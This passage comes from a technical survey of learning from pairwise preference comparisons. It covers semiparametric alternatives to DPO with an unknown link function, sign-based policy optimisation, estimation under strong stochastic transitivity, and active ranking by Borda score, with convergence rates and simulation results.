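Kallus turns the identification result into a learning method by rearranging the policy formula. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). For two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels, so the reward gap is β times

t = log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)].

The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ is then F(βt). Since F is unknown, β can be absorbed into a single unknown link, Ψ(t) = F(βt). Statisticians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both responses affect the outcome only through one number, the index t. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, fits the same index but assumes a logistic link.

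Economists had already studied this problem for yes-or-no choices. In 1983, Stephen Cosslett showed how to maximise the likelihood over both the link and the coefficients. In 1993, Roger Klein and Richard Spady gave an estimator with the best large-sample accuracy possible when the link is unknown. These economists wanted to estimate a short list of coefficients, whereas Kallus wants to learn a policy that may be a neural network.

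Kallus proposes three estimators. One of them, profiled SPO (PSPO), follows Cosslett. For each candidate policy, the learner sorts the comparisons by their index and finds the increasing function that best fits the outcomes. An efficient algorithm finds this function by averaging neighbouring outcomes wherever they are out of order. The learner then chooses the policy whose best-fitting link gives the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that this policy converges to the right one, but gives no rate. The fitted link is a step function that can change abruptly with the policy, so the objective is rough and hard to optimise.

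Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady and replaces the step function with a smooth curve, estimated from the outcomes of comparisons with similar indices. It builds the likelihood so that a small error in this curve has only a second-order effect on the policy. For example, an error of 0.1 in the link contributes on the order of 0.01. The curve need not be increasing, so the method cannot distinguish a policy's index from its negative, and the learner has to check afterwards that higher indices go with more wins.

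Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link by looking at comparisons in pairs. If the second response won in one comparison and lost in the other, the index should usually be higher for the comparison where the second response won. The learner chooses the policy for which this holds most often. If the link is increasing, the true index is optimal by this criterion, whatever the link's exact shape.

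Kallus bounds the distance between the learned and true log-ratios log(π/π_ref), after shifting and scaling to make them as close as possible. This distance in turn bounds the error of the policy at the chosen KL budget. For a policy class of effective dimension v, both OSPO and RSPO have an error of order √(v log m/m) after m comparisons, which is the benchmark rate with an extra logarithm.

The rates for OSPO and RSPO differ for richer classes. Suppose the logarithm of the number of indices needed to approximate the whole class to within ε grows like ε^(−p), so a larger p means a richer class. OSPO's error then falls as m^(−1/(2+p)) for p below 2. At p = 2, Kallus gives a rate of about m^(−1/4) for OSPO and m^(−1/12) for RSPO under an additional condition that makes the two comparable. Halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons at the first rate and about 4,000 times as many at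 the second.

These rates assume that the policy class contains the best policy and that the link's slope stays above zero over the relevant range, as in the benchmark. The data must also cover the responses that the reference model produces, which is automatic if that model generated the responses in the data. Kallus also strengthens the identification condition by requiring that a candidate index that nearly determines the true one through some curve also nearly determ ​ine it through a straight line. This condition is hard to check for a neural network.

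The most questionable assumption is that all comparisons share one link. Annotators may agree more about arithmetic than about poetry, even when the reward gaps are equal. If each pair can have its own link, and the better response is only guaranteed to win more than half the time, the learner can infer only the sign of each gap from the comparisons. Kallus explains that the learner can then generally identify little beyond a linear index. Even for a linear index, the classical estimator's error falls only as m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the usual m^(−1/2) rate.

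Kallus tested the estimators on simulated preferences, with ten responses per prompt and a link that is an equal mixture of two logistic curves. When the curves coincide, the link is logistic. When they are furthest apart, a reward gap of 0.75 gives a win probability of only 0.52, compared with 0.95 under the logistic link, while a reward gap of 3 makes a win almost certain. Across 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 comparisons each, all the methods did well under the logistic link. DPO got worse as the curves moved apart. PSPO started somewhat worse but changed little, and OSPO did best throughout. The practical version of RSPO also got worse, because it uses a logistic loss instead of the theory's step function.

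A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores and the same family of links in place of annotators. DPO again performed worse when the link wasn't logistic. RSPO was the most reliable alternative here, since PSPO and OSPO were noisy. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. Both experiments impose the mismatch artificially, so they show how a wrong link can harm DPO but not how wrong the logistic link is for real annotators.

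### Using only the sign of a preference

A learner who can request new comparisons during training has another option, which is to improve the policy without estimating either the reward or the link. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do this for general reinforcement learning, where a policy produces a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions such as a robot's attempt to walk. The value V of a policy is the average reward of its trajectories. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

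1. Draw a random direction v in the space of the policy's d parameters, and create a second policy by moving the parameters θ a small distance μ along v.
2. Run both policies to produce N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch.
3. Ask an annotator which batch in each pair is better on average.
4. Take a majority vote over the N answers.
5. Move θ a fixed distance along v if the perturbed policy won the vote, and the same distance in the opposite direction if it lost.

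For a small perturbation, the change in value is approximately μ times the inner product of v with the gradient of V. The sign of this change shows whether V increases or decreases along v. In a space with many dimensions, a single random direction approximates the gradient poorly, but the steps point along the gradient on average. The link matters only in step 3, where the better batch must win more than half the time.

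After T steps with trajectories of length H, the expected size of the gradient is at most of order

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

up to logarithmic factors. F′(0) is the slope of the link at even odds, and ε_D is roughly the smallest difference in value that comparisons between batches of size D can reliably detect. The bound describes convergence to a stationary policy, where small changes bring no improvement. Such a policy need not be the best one.

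If we ignore ε_D, reducing the gradient to ε takes about dH/ε² steps, with d²/(F′(0)²ε⁴) comparisons per step. The total is d³H/(F′(0)²ε⁶), so halving ε takes 64 times as many comparisons.

The same authors' earlier method, ZPG, needs to know the link. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, also perturb the policy, but they ask for M judgements on each pair of trajectories. The share of annotators who prefer one trajectory estimates F of the reward gap, and inverting F gives the gap itself. Averaging these gaps shows how much the value changes as well as in which direction, so the method can take larger steps where the slope is steeper. Its rate is

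Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N,

where N is now the number of perturbations per step. The first term has the form of a bound on the squared gradient, because the usual rate for the gradient itself is √(d/T). Read that way, both methods need the same order of steps. Multiplying out the remaining terms gives ZPG a total of d⁸H³/ε¹⁰ judgements, more than Sign-SZPO. But both are upper bounds and may be loose, so this doesn't mean that knowing the link is a disadvantage.

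The more important difference is ε_D, which has no counterpart in ZPG's bound. A majority vote shows which policy wins more often, and this may not be the one with the higher average reward. In a version of Zhang and Ying's example, a safe policy always earns 1. A risky policy earns 5 with probability 0.18, 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.1. Under the logistic link, an annotator who compares single trajectories prefers the risky policy only 44% of the time, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to favor the safe policy, even though its average reward is lower. ZPG avoids this mistake because it recovers the reward gaps before averaging them.

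Part of this problem comes from the unknown link function rather than from the majority vote. If the only possible rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5, comparisons between individual trajectories show that the top reward is further above 2 than 2 is above 0, so it must exceed 4. The risky policy is better only if the top reward exceeds about 4.4, and the learner can't tell from these comparisons whether it does. If some trajectories also earned 3 and 4, the learner could measure the top reward with the ruler described earlier, although Sign-SZPO doesn't attempt this.

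Larger batches help because their averages lie closer to the policies' true values. Zhang and Ying show that ε_D is at most of order H/√D, up to logarithmic factors. Under the bound, D must therefore grow 16-fold to halve the gradient. People may struggle to judge the average quality of even a few long trajectories. A linear link avoids this problem because the average preference probability then depends only on the average reward gap.

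Zhang and Ying tested both methods on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each of 1,000 steps used one pair of trajectories and 101 simulated annotators. ZPG always assumed a logistic link. The average rewards of the final policies over 50 runs were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
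| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When ZPG had the right link, Sign-SZPO, which ignores the link, finished about 8% behind it on HalfCheetah and under 1% behind on Hopper. With the wrong link, ZPG finished 13% and 6% behind Sign-SZPO. ZPG still learned useful behaviour because inverting the wrong increasing function changes the size of an estimated gap but not its sign. The robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so these tasks hardly test the weakness that ε_D measures. They also show how loose the bound is. The policies had about 6,000 parameters, so d³ alone is about 200 billion, but 101,000 judgements were enough for large improvements.

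### The price of not knowing the link

For a policy class of moderate dimension and a smooth shared link, not knowing the link worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor, because the link is a function of one variable and so is fairly easy to estimate. OSPO's second-order property reduces this effect further, although ordinary kernel smoothing may be too slow if the link is not very smooth.

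Learning a reward of unknown form can take far more comparisons than learning an unknown link function. Sun and colleagues bound the error in preference probabilities for a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on d-dimensional embeddings. With m comparisons, their bound falls as m^(−a/(a+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where a reflects the smoothness of the true reward. If a = 2 and d = 4,096, halving the bound would take 2^2049 times as many comparisons. Real embeddings have more structure than this worst case assumes, but estimating a function of thousands of variables is still much harder than estimating a link function of one variable.

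Not knowing the link increases the constants in the sample complexity by an amount that depends on the features. For a linear reward, standard large-sample theory implies that the learner must use some of the information in the data to estimate the link. The information left for estimating the weights comes from variation in feature differences among pairs with the same reward gap. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the learner loses only information about the scale of the weights, so their direction is as easy to learn as with a known link of unknown scale. The loss can be larger for other distributions, and Kallus's bounds do not specify the constants.

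The clearest drawback of leaving the link unknown is computational. The best link changes with the policy, and the joint problem generally loses the convexity that made the benchmark easy to fit. In the Qwen3 experiment, PSPO had to refit its link every 50 gradient steps, while OSPO kept a memory of up to 4,096 past comparisons. RSPO's objective contains m² terms, though training can sample them in small batches. Kallus's theorems assume that the learner finds the exact optimum, which none of these procedures guarantees for a neural network.

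## A common ranking without scores: strong stochastic transitivity

In a score-difference model, one number per item determines every comparison probability, however flexible the link. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only an order in which, if i ranks above j, then P(i,k) ≥ P(j,k) for every third item k. There are no scores to estimate, so the target is the preference matrix itself, for a fixed list of n items such as the teams in a league. In their paper on stochastically transitive models, Shah and colleagues analyze how much harder this matrix is to estimate when the learner assumes only an order. They measure error as before, by the squared error averaged over all entries.

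Once the items are in ranked order, the entries of such a matrix never fall from left to right along a row and never rise from top to bottom of a column. The car buyer from the first section, who goes by fuel economy when it differs enough and otherwise by comfort, is an example. The four cars go 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre, and car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. The probabilities that the row car beats the column car are:

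| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Car 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
| Car 4 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 4/8 |

A group of eight perfectly consistent people can produce the same table. Four rank the cars 1, 2, 3, 4; two rank them 2, 1, 4, 3; one ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3; and one ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4.

### How badly score models can miss

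Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of items from four up, some strongly transitive matrices stay a constant distance from every score-difference model, whatever its link. One such matrix divides the items into four equal groups, numbered 1 to 4, and every item behaves like the car with its group's number. Given one item from each group, a score-difference model must predict either that item 1 beats item 2 no more often than item 3 beats item 4, or that item 1 beats item 3 at least as often as item 2 beats item 4. The true probabilities are 6/8 and 5/8 for the first two pairs, and 7/8 and 1 for the other two. Either prediction closes or reverses a true gap of 1/8, so at least one probability is off by 1/16 or more. This happens for every choice of one item per group, so the average error can't shrink as the list grows.

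The constant is small, however. For this matrix, the best fit over all scores and all links has a mean squared error of 1/1024, or about 3 percentage points for a typical entry. With little data, this error would hardly be noticeable. Fixing the link as well can make the error larger. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the error of a Thurstone fit levelled off at a constant for several kinds of strongly transitive matrix, including one in which each item beats every lower-ranked item with probability 0.9.

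There is some evidence that real choices behave this way. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which the economists Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every parametric link function they tried but usually did not reject strong transitivity.

### Nearly the same rate as with scores

Suppose that annotators compare every pair once. Shah and colleagues' main theorem shows that the minimax error for strongly transitive matrices is between c/n and C(log n)²/n, for constants c and C. With scores and a known, well-behaved link, the minimax error is of order 1/n. Dropping the scores therefore increases the error by at most a factor of order (log n)², even though the class of matrices is far larger.

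The lower bound comes from a case in which the learner knows the ranking and knows that every item is certain to beat all items two or more places below it. Only the n − 1 probabilities between neighbours are unknown. Each can be anything from 0.5 to 1 without affecting the others, and the learner sees one comparison for each. One comparison leaves a squared error of constant order in each estimate, so the total is of order n. Averaged over n² entries, the error is of order 1/n.

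For the upper bound, Shah and colleagues analyse least squares. Let Y be the table of outcomes, with a 1 where the row item won and a 0 where it lost. The estimator P̂ is the strongly transitive matrix closest to Y. Write Δ for its error P̂ − P, and W for the noise Y − P. Since P is itself strongly transitive, P̂ must be at least as close to Y as P is, and expanding the squares gives

½ Σ Δ(i,j)² ≤ Σ Δ(i,j) W(i,j).

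The right-hand side is large only if the error correlates with the noise. For a fixed Δ, the sum would have mean zero and a typical size proportional to ‖Δ‖, the square root of ΣΔ². But the estimator in effect picks whichever of many candidates best fits the noise. Among K candidates, the largest sum is about √(log K) times the typical one, so ‖Δ‖² is of order log K.

There are n! possible rankings, but the logarithm of n! is only about n log n. For 1,000 items, log n! is about 5,900, compared with a million entries in the matrix. Each ranking has infinitely many monotone matrices, but a finite set approximates them well enough and adds a term of order n(log n)². Dividing the sum of the two terms by n² gives the upper bound.

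The theorem determines the exponent more precisely than the error. At n = 1,000, (log n)² is about 48, so the two bounds are far apart even before accounting for the unknown constants.

The low price of dropping scores also depends on how much data there is. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations*, derive the minimax rate for any number m of randomly chosen comparisons. They do this for a slightly larger class of matrices and note that the results carry over with minimal changes. Up to logarithms, the error is n/m until m reaches n², then 1/√m until m reaches n⁴, and n²/m after that. With scores it is n/m throughout. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the comparisons needed are:

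| Typical error in a probability | Scores, known link | Common ranking only | Every pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

The learner needs little more than the ranking to reach low accuracy. Higher accuracy requires precise estimates of half a million separate probabilities, and knowing that they rise and fall with the ranking helps less as the required accuracy increases. In the last row it doesn't help at all, and the learner may as well average the outcomes for each pair.

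### A fast method and what it loses

Nobody knows how to compute the least-squares estimator quickly. For a given ranking, finding the closest monotone matrix is a convex problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. But the full class is the union of n! sets of matrices, one per ranking, and the obvious method tries them all. Shah and colleagues suspect that no method can compute the estimator in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

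Singular value thresholding is a fast alternative. It has three steps:

1. Write Y as a sum of simple matrices (its singular value decomposition), each with a singular value that measures its size.
2. Subtract a threshold of 2.1√n from every singular value, and drop the components that fall below zero.
3. Add up what remains.

The threshold works because random noise spreads over many components, and with high probability all their singular values are below the threshold. Any component of Y above it must therefore come at least partly from P. A strongly transitive matrix can also be approximated by sorting the items into s bands by expected number of wins and replacing each row with one representative row from its band. Two rows in the same band have totals that differ by at most n/s, and since one row is at least as large as the other in every entry, their squared difference is also at most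 n/s. The average squared error per entry is therefore at most 1/s.

Keeping s components adds noise of about s/n per entry. The total error, 1/s + s/n, is smallest at s = √n, where it is of order 1/√n. Shah and colleagues show that no other threshold improves on this. A low threshold keeps too much noise when all items are equally good, and a high one removes too much signal when the higher-ranked item always wins, because that matrix has many medium-sized singular values.

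For 1,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, least squares has a squared error of 0.001 and thresholding 0.032. A typical estimated probability is therefore off by about 3 percentage points with least squares and 18 with thresholding. An optimal method could match thresholding with about 1/32 of the comparisons. Fitting scores also works better than thresholding when the data come from scores. In the simulations, the error of the Thurstone fit shrank at a rate of order 1/n on both Thurstone and Bradley–Terry data, while the error of thresholding shrank more slowly.

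### The gap between fast and optimal methods

Statisticians have narrowed this gap in steps, partly through better analysis and partly through better algorithms. For one comparison per pair:

| Result | Error, up to logarithms | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's first analysis of thresholding (2014) | n^(−1/4) | 0.18 |
| Shah and colleagues' analysis of thresholding | n^(−1/2) | 0.032 |
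| Polynomial-time algorithm of Mao and colleagues | n^(−3/4) | 0.0056 |
| Any method, with unlimited computing | n^(−1) | 0.001 |

A simpler method than thresholding also reaches n^(−1/2). Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *Feeling the Bern*, rank the items by their number of wins, shuffle the largest group of items whose totals are too close to separate, and find the closest monotone matrix for the resulting order. Unlike thresholding, their method always returns a strongly transitive matrix.

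Win totals lose information because they mix informative opponents with uninformative ones. Suppose one item always beats a particular set of √n opponents, another always loses to them, and the two do equally well against everyone else. Their totals differ by √n on average, which is about the size of the random variation in a total of n comparisons. But the difference is obvious from the results against those √n opponents alone. Counting wins against groups of opponents recovers part of this information. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (Mao et al., 2018), which first announced the n^(−3/4) rate, conjectures that no algorithm restricted to such partial totals can do better.

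Later work treats finding the order and estimating the probabilities as separate problems. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) does this for a table of experts and questions, in which a better expert is at least as likely to be right on every question. As its title indicates, it is about a fast method that orders the experts as accurately as any method can. Every strongly transitive preference matrix is such a table, with items as experts and opponents as questions, so a method for ordering experts can also order items. But the experts' table has less structure, so the best rate for it need not be the best rate for preferences.

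The strongest evidence that some gap is unavoidable uses a different measure of performance. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright compare a method's error with that of a learner who knows that k of the n items are interchangeable. Such a learner can reach a total squared error of order n − k, up to logarithmic factors, so the problem is much easier when most items are interchangeable. They show that a modified least-squares method comes within logarithmic factors of this benchmark for every k without being told k. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can get closer to the benchmark than a factor of about √n. That conjecture says that no fast algorithm can find a small group of mutually linked points hidden in a random network.

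This doesn't rule out a fast method with the optimal worst-case rate. With n = 10,000 items, all but 100 of them interchangeable, the benchmark is a total error of around 100. A method that is √n = 100 times worse has a total error of 10,000, but averaged over 100 million entries that is still 1/n, the optimal worst-case rate. Mao and colleagues report that several statisticians have nevertheless conjectured that fast methods can't achieve this rate in general.

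The gap also depends on how error is measured and how much data there is. If error is measured as the largest over items instead of the average, the best possible rate is n^(−1/2), and fast methods already reach it. For the average error, Mao and colleagues' algorithm also becomes optimal when the number of comparisons is large enough.

Polynomial-time methods can also reach 1/n for some matrices. Shah and colleagues show that if the better item in every pair wins with a probability at least some fixed margin above 0.5, it is enough to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest outcomes and then fit a monotone matrix to it. The running time of their method grows as such a high power of n that they couldn't include it in their simulations.

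Without the margin, this approach fails. Suppose two groups of items are evenly matched with each other, but the first always beats a third group and the second beats it three times in four. Swapping the first two groups in the ranking contradicts no more outcomes on average, so counting contradictions can't identify the better group, even though their results against the third group do.

### Designs that leave the order open

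These rates assume that annotators compare every pair, or a random selection of pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, a fixed design also works as long as it connects all the items. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that a connected design may not be enough under strong stochastic transitivity.

The star design, which worked well under Bradley–Terry, shows why. Suppose that the higher item always wins and the central item is the best. The central item then wins every comparison, so the data contain nothing about the order of the others. The learner can do no better than guess 0.5 for each remaining pair, for a mean squared error of about 1/4, and repeating the same comparisons doesn't reduce this error. With scores, the learner could compare two items through a third, but with only a ranking it can do so only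 if their results against the third differ.

Pananjady and colleagues prove a constant error of this kind for many common designs. The error arises partly because their worst case lets an adversary choose where each item goes in the design. If the experimenter assigns items to places at random, the error can go to zero for many of the same designs, at a rate that depends on how many comparisons each item is in.

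### Weaker forms of transitivity

Psychologists also use two weaker conditions. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.6, strong transitivity requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.7, the larger of the two. Moderate transitivity requires only the smaller, 0.6, and weak transitivity requires only 0.5. Both weaker conditions still give a ranking in which the higher item wins at least half the time.

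Assuming only moderate transitivity barely helps in estimating the probabilities. With one comparison per pair, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error stays above a constant, however many items there are. Weak transitivity allows even more matrices, so the same lower bound holds.

Their construction starts from a known ranking. Let the higher item win with probability 0.51, except when it is in an odd position and the lower item is in an even one. In that case the probability can be anything from 0.51 to 1. (Shah and colleagues use exactly 0.5 in place of 0.51, but this creates ties that can break the condition.)

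To check moderate transitivity, we take an item in an odd position, one below it in an even position, and any third item between them. If the middle item is in an odd position, the top item beats it with probability 0.51. If the middle item is in an even position, it beats the bottom item with probability 0.51. Either way, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.51, so the condition puts no further limit on the top item's probability of beating the bottom one. Strong transitivity would have used the larger probability, so these entries would have constrained one another.

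With 100 items, this leaves 1,275 of the 4,950 probabilities completely free, compared with 99 in the lower-bound example for strong transitivity. Comparisons of other pairs give no information about a free probability, so the learner must compare each free pair repeatedly. A typical error of ε therefore requires on the order of n²/ε² comparisons, as many as with no structure. A learner who wants only the ranking or the best item doesn't need to know most of these probabilities.

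## Ranking by average win rate when pairs can be chosen

A learner who wants only an order, or only the best few items, can choose pairs as results come in and stop comparing an item once its place is clear. The Borda score, an item's average win rate against the others, gives an order even when preferences run in cycles and the items have no common ranking. If strong transitivity holds, sorting by Borda score recovers the common ranking.

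*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies how many comparisons a learner needs to sort all n items correctly into groups of given sizes by Borda score, with probability at least 1 − δ. Two groups can separate the best item or the top ten from the rest, and n groups of one item each make a full ranking. The learner assumes nothing about the preference matrix except that items on opposite sides of a group boundary have different scores.

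### Settling items one by one

The algorithm works in rounds. In each round it does the following:

1. Compare every undecided item with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items.
2. Update the item's win rate so far.
3. If the win rate is far enough from the group boundaries, assign the item to its group and stop testing it.

Settled items stay in the pool of opponents because the Borda score is an average over the whole list. The method doesn't depend on any model because an item beats a random opponent with probability equal to its Borda score, whatever the matrix looks like. The learner's task is therefore equivalent to sorting n coins by their unknown biases, a standard problem in the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how to divide a limited number of trials among uncertain options.

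To decide when a win rate is far enough from a boundary, the algorithm uses a margin of error that shrinks with the number of rounds t:

α = √[log(125 n log(1.12 t)/δ)/t].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every item's observed win rate stays within α of its true Borda score in every round. When the goal is to find the top k items, an item joins the top group once its win rate exceeds that of the item currently ranked k + 1 by more than 4α. Half of this margin allows for errors in the two win rates, and the other half allows for the possibility that the item ranked k + 1 doesn't belong there.

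The margin is conservative. With ten items and δ = 0.1, an item still needs a lead of about 0.14 after 10,000 rounds. In their main simulations, Heckel and colleagues used a value of α about a fifth as large. This cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 20, but their theorem does not cover this smaller value.

### The cost of small gaps

Let τ(i) be the i-th highest Borda score. When the goal is to find the top k items, the gap Δ(i) is τ(i) − τ(k+1) for an item in the top k and τ(k) − τ(i) for any other item. If the ranking is divided into more than two groups, an item in a middle group has a boundary on each side, and Δ(i) is the smaller of its two gaps.

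An item leaves the algorithm once α has fallen to about an eighth of its gap, which takes on the order of log(n/δ)/Δ(i)² comparisons. Adding these up gives a total of order

log(n/δ) × Σ 1/Δ(i)²,

apart from a factor that grows like the logarithm of a logarithm.

Heckel and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. If each win probability of an item just outside the top k is raised by the item's gap Δ, the item now belongs in the top group, so a reliable method has to give a different answer. Only the item's own comparisons have changed, each by Δ, and detecting a shift of that size takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² of them. Applying the same argument to every item gives a lower bound of order log(1/2δ) × Σ 1/Δ(i)². This bound holds for each matrix with probabilities between 3/8 and 5/8, not just the hardest one, provided that the method is also reliable on all matrices with probabilities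 between 1/8 and 7/8.

### What choosing the pairs saves

Without the freedom to choose, the obvious method is to compare random pairs and count wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that this finds the top k with on the order of n log n/(τ(k) − τ(k+1))² comparisons, again for any preference matrix. With random pairs no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it knows that the data follow Bradley–Terry. (The constant leaves a lot of room. The gap at which counting is sure to work is 56 times the gap at which every method can fail, so the numbers of comparisons differ by a factor of about 3,000.)

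The passive count uses the gap at the boundary for every item, whereas the adaptive count uses each item's own gap. Suppose that 100 items have Borda scores spaced 0.0025 apart and the learner wants the top ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the passive method needs 16 million comparisons and the adaptive method about 510,000. The two items next to the boundary account for more than 60% of the adaptive total, while the weakest item needs only about 20 comparisons.

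Choosing the pairs doesn't reduce the number of questions if all the top items have one score and all the others have another, because every item is then equally hard to place. It also doesn't help with a full ranking of the evenly spaced items, since each has a neighbour 0.0025 away. Heckel and colleagues looked at scores from two online surveys, one on environmental proposals for New York City and one on education proposals for the OECD. They conclude that choosing the pairs would have greatly reduced the number of questions needed to find the best proposals.

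Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Spectral MLE, an earlier method whose guarantees assume Bradley–Terry. They simulated 500 items and used each method to find the top 125. Both methods always found the correct set on Bradley–Terry and Thurstone data. Spectral MLE often failed when the data satisfied only strong transitivity, or when they came from two groups of judges with opposite rankings. It also failed when a single item broke the pattern by always beating a quarter of the others and always losing to the rest. Counting made no mistakes in these cases and ran about 100,000 times faster.

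These failures must come from how Spectral MLE computes its scores, not from the logistic formula itself. The simulations compared every pair equally often, and in that design a fully optimised Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items by total wins, whatever the true preferences are. Adaptive methods deliberately compare some pairs more often than others, and a Bradley–Terry fit then no longer guarantees this order.

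### Why knowing the link hardly helps

Heckel and colleagues' second theorem shows that a method that knows the data follow Bradley–Terry needs fewer comparisons than the adaptive algorithm, which ignores any structure in the data, by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as all the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The same holds for any other known link function whose slope is neither too small nor too large.

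The first part of the theorem is a lower bound for methods that have to be reliable only on matrices of the form P(i,j) = F(s(i) − s(j)), with F known and every probability between p and 1 − p. Such a method still needs at least

c × log(1/2δ) × Σ 1/Δ(i)²

comparisons on average. The constant c is proportional to p times the square of the ratio between the smallest and largest slopes of the link.

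The proof resembles the one without a model. It raises one item's score s until the item enters the top group, and leaves the other scores essentially unchanged. Bradley–Terry gives each item its own score, so even a learner that knows the other 99 scores exactly can learn the hundredth only from that item's own matches. The model helps the learner interpret each match by accounting for the opponent's strength. But each outcome is still one bit, and when no pair is very lopsided, this correction changes only the constant factor in the number of matches needed.

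Matching items with similar scores against each other also reduces the number of comparisons by no more than a constant factor. If two scores differ by a small amount h, a smooth link gives the better item a win probability of about 0.5 plus the link's slope times h. The two items' win rates against a random opponent also differ by roughly the slope times h. But the difference between two estimated win rates includes the noise in both, so one direct match provides about as much information as four matches against random opponents, two for each item.

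This bound depends on the gaps between Borda scores, and the second part of the theorem shows that assuming Bradley–Terry does not rule out the hard problems, where those gaps are small. For any preference matrix with probabilities between p and 1 − p, and any continuous and strictly increasing link, there is a score-based matrix within the same limits that has exactly the same Borda scores, and hence the same sum of inverse squared gaps. The score-based matrix is therefore just as hard to rank, though it may describe the original poorly. Under the logistic link, it is the Bradley–Terry model that fits the original best when every pair counts equally, because such a fit reproduces each item's average win rate.

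"At most a logarithmic factor" describes growth, though, and the constants in the theory are far apart. The upper bound in the proof contains a factor of 654, while c is below 0.17 even when every probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8. A method designed for Bradley–Terry could need considerably fewer comparisons without contradicting the theorem, so the simulations are a better guide to practice.

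The theorem also depends on each item's score being able to vary independently of the others. In the linear reward model used as the benchmark, all responses' rewards depend on the same d weights, so raising one response's reward also changes the reward of at least one other. Comparisons of other responses therefore carry information about that response's reward. The shared features, not the link function, reduce the number of comparisons needed.

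### When outcomes are nearly certain

The constant c shrinks towards zero as probabilities approach 0 and 1, and assuming a model can then reduce the number of comparisons by much more than a logarithmic factor. Heckel and colleagues give the example of a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores. As the spacing grows without limit, the better item becomes certain to win, and finding the best item becomes an ordinary sorting problem that takes on the order of n log n comparisons. Their algorithm takes on the order of n² log n. For 100 items, that is about 460 comparisons versus 46,000, ignoring constants.

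The algorithm does badly because it tests items against random opponents. The best and second-best items both beat everything else, so their records differ only when they meet each other, which happens in one match out of 99. A single direct match would show which is better. The smooth-link argument for using random opponents no longer applies when outcomes are nearly certain.

In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues compared their algorithm with two adaptive methods that assume more structure. PLPAC assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, and uses noisy sorting. Beat the Mean assumes strong transitivity and one further condition. All three had to find the best item in Bradley–Terry data with an error probability of at most 0.1. The win probability in the most lopsided pair was varied from 0.65 to 0.99. The model-free algorithm used the fewest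 comparisons over much of this range, and the other two needed fewer only when some outcomes were close to certain.

The next experiment started from a Bradley–Terry model with strengths 10, 9, …, 1 and replaced a growing share of the preference probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. The model-free algorithm kept finding the item with the highest Borda score. PLPAC and Beat the Mean used very large numbers of comparisons and had very high error rates, even when the departure from Bradley–Terry was slight. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that neither method was built for such data. The definition of success also favours their algorithm, because once some probabilities are random, the item with the highest Borda score need not be the one that beats the others head to head.

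### Where a common ranking helps more than a link

Direct matches can be worth more than random ones even when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the better item wins every match with probability 1/2 + γ, however far apart the two items are in the ranking. This matrix satisfies strong transitivity, but no smooth link produces it, because the win probability jumps as soon as one item is better. As Shah and Wainwright point out, neighbouring Borda scores then differ by only about 2γ/n. With 100 items and γ = 0.1, the gap is 0.002, and the sum of inverse squared gaps for finding the best item is about 650,000. A learner who assumes a common ranking can compare the leading candidates directly and needs on the order of n/γ² comparisons, or 10,000.

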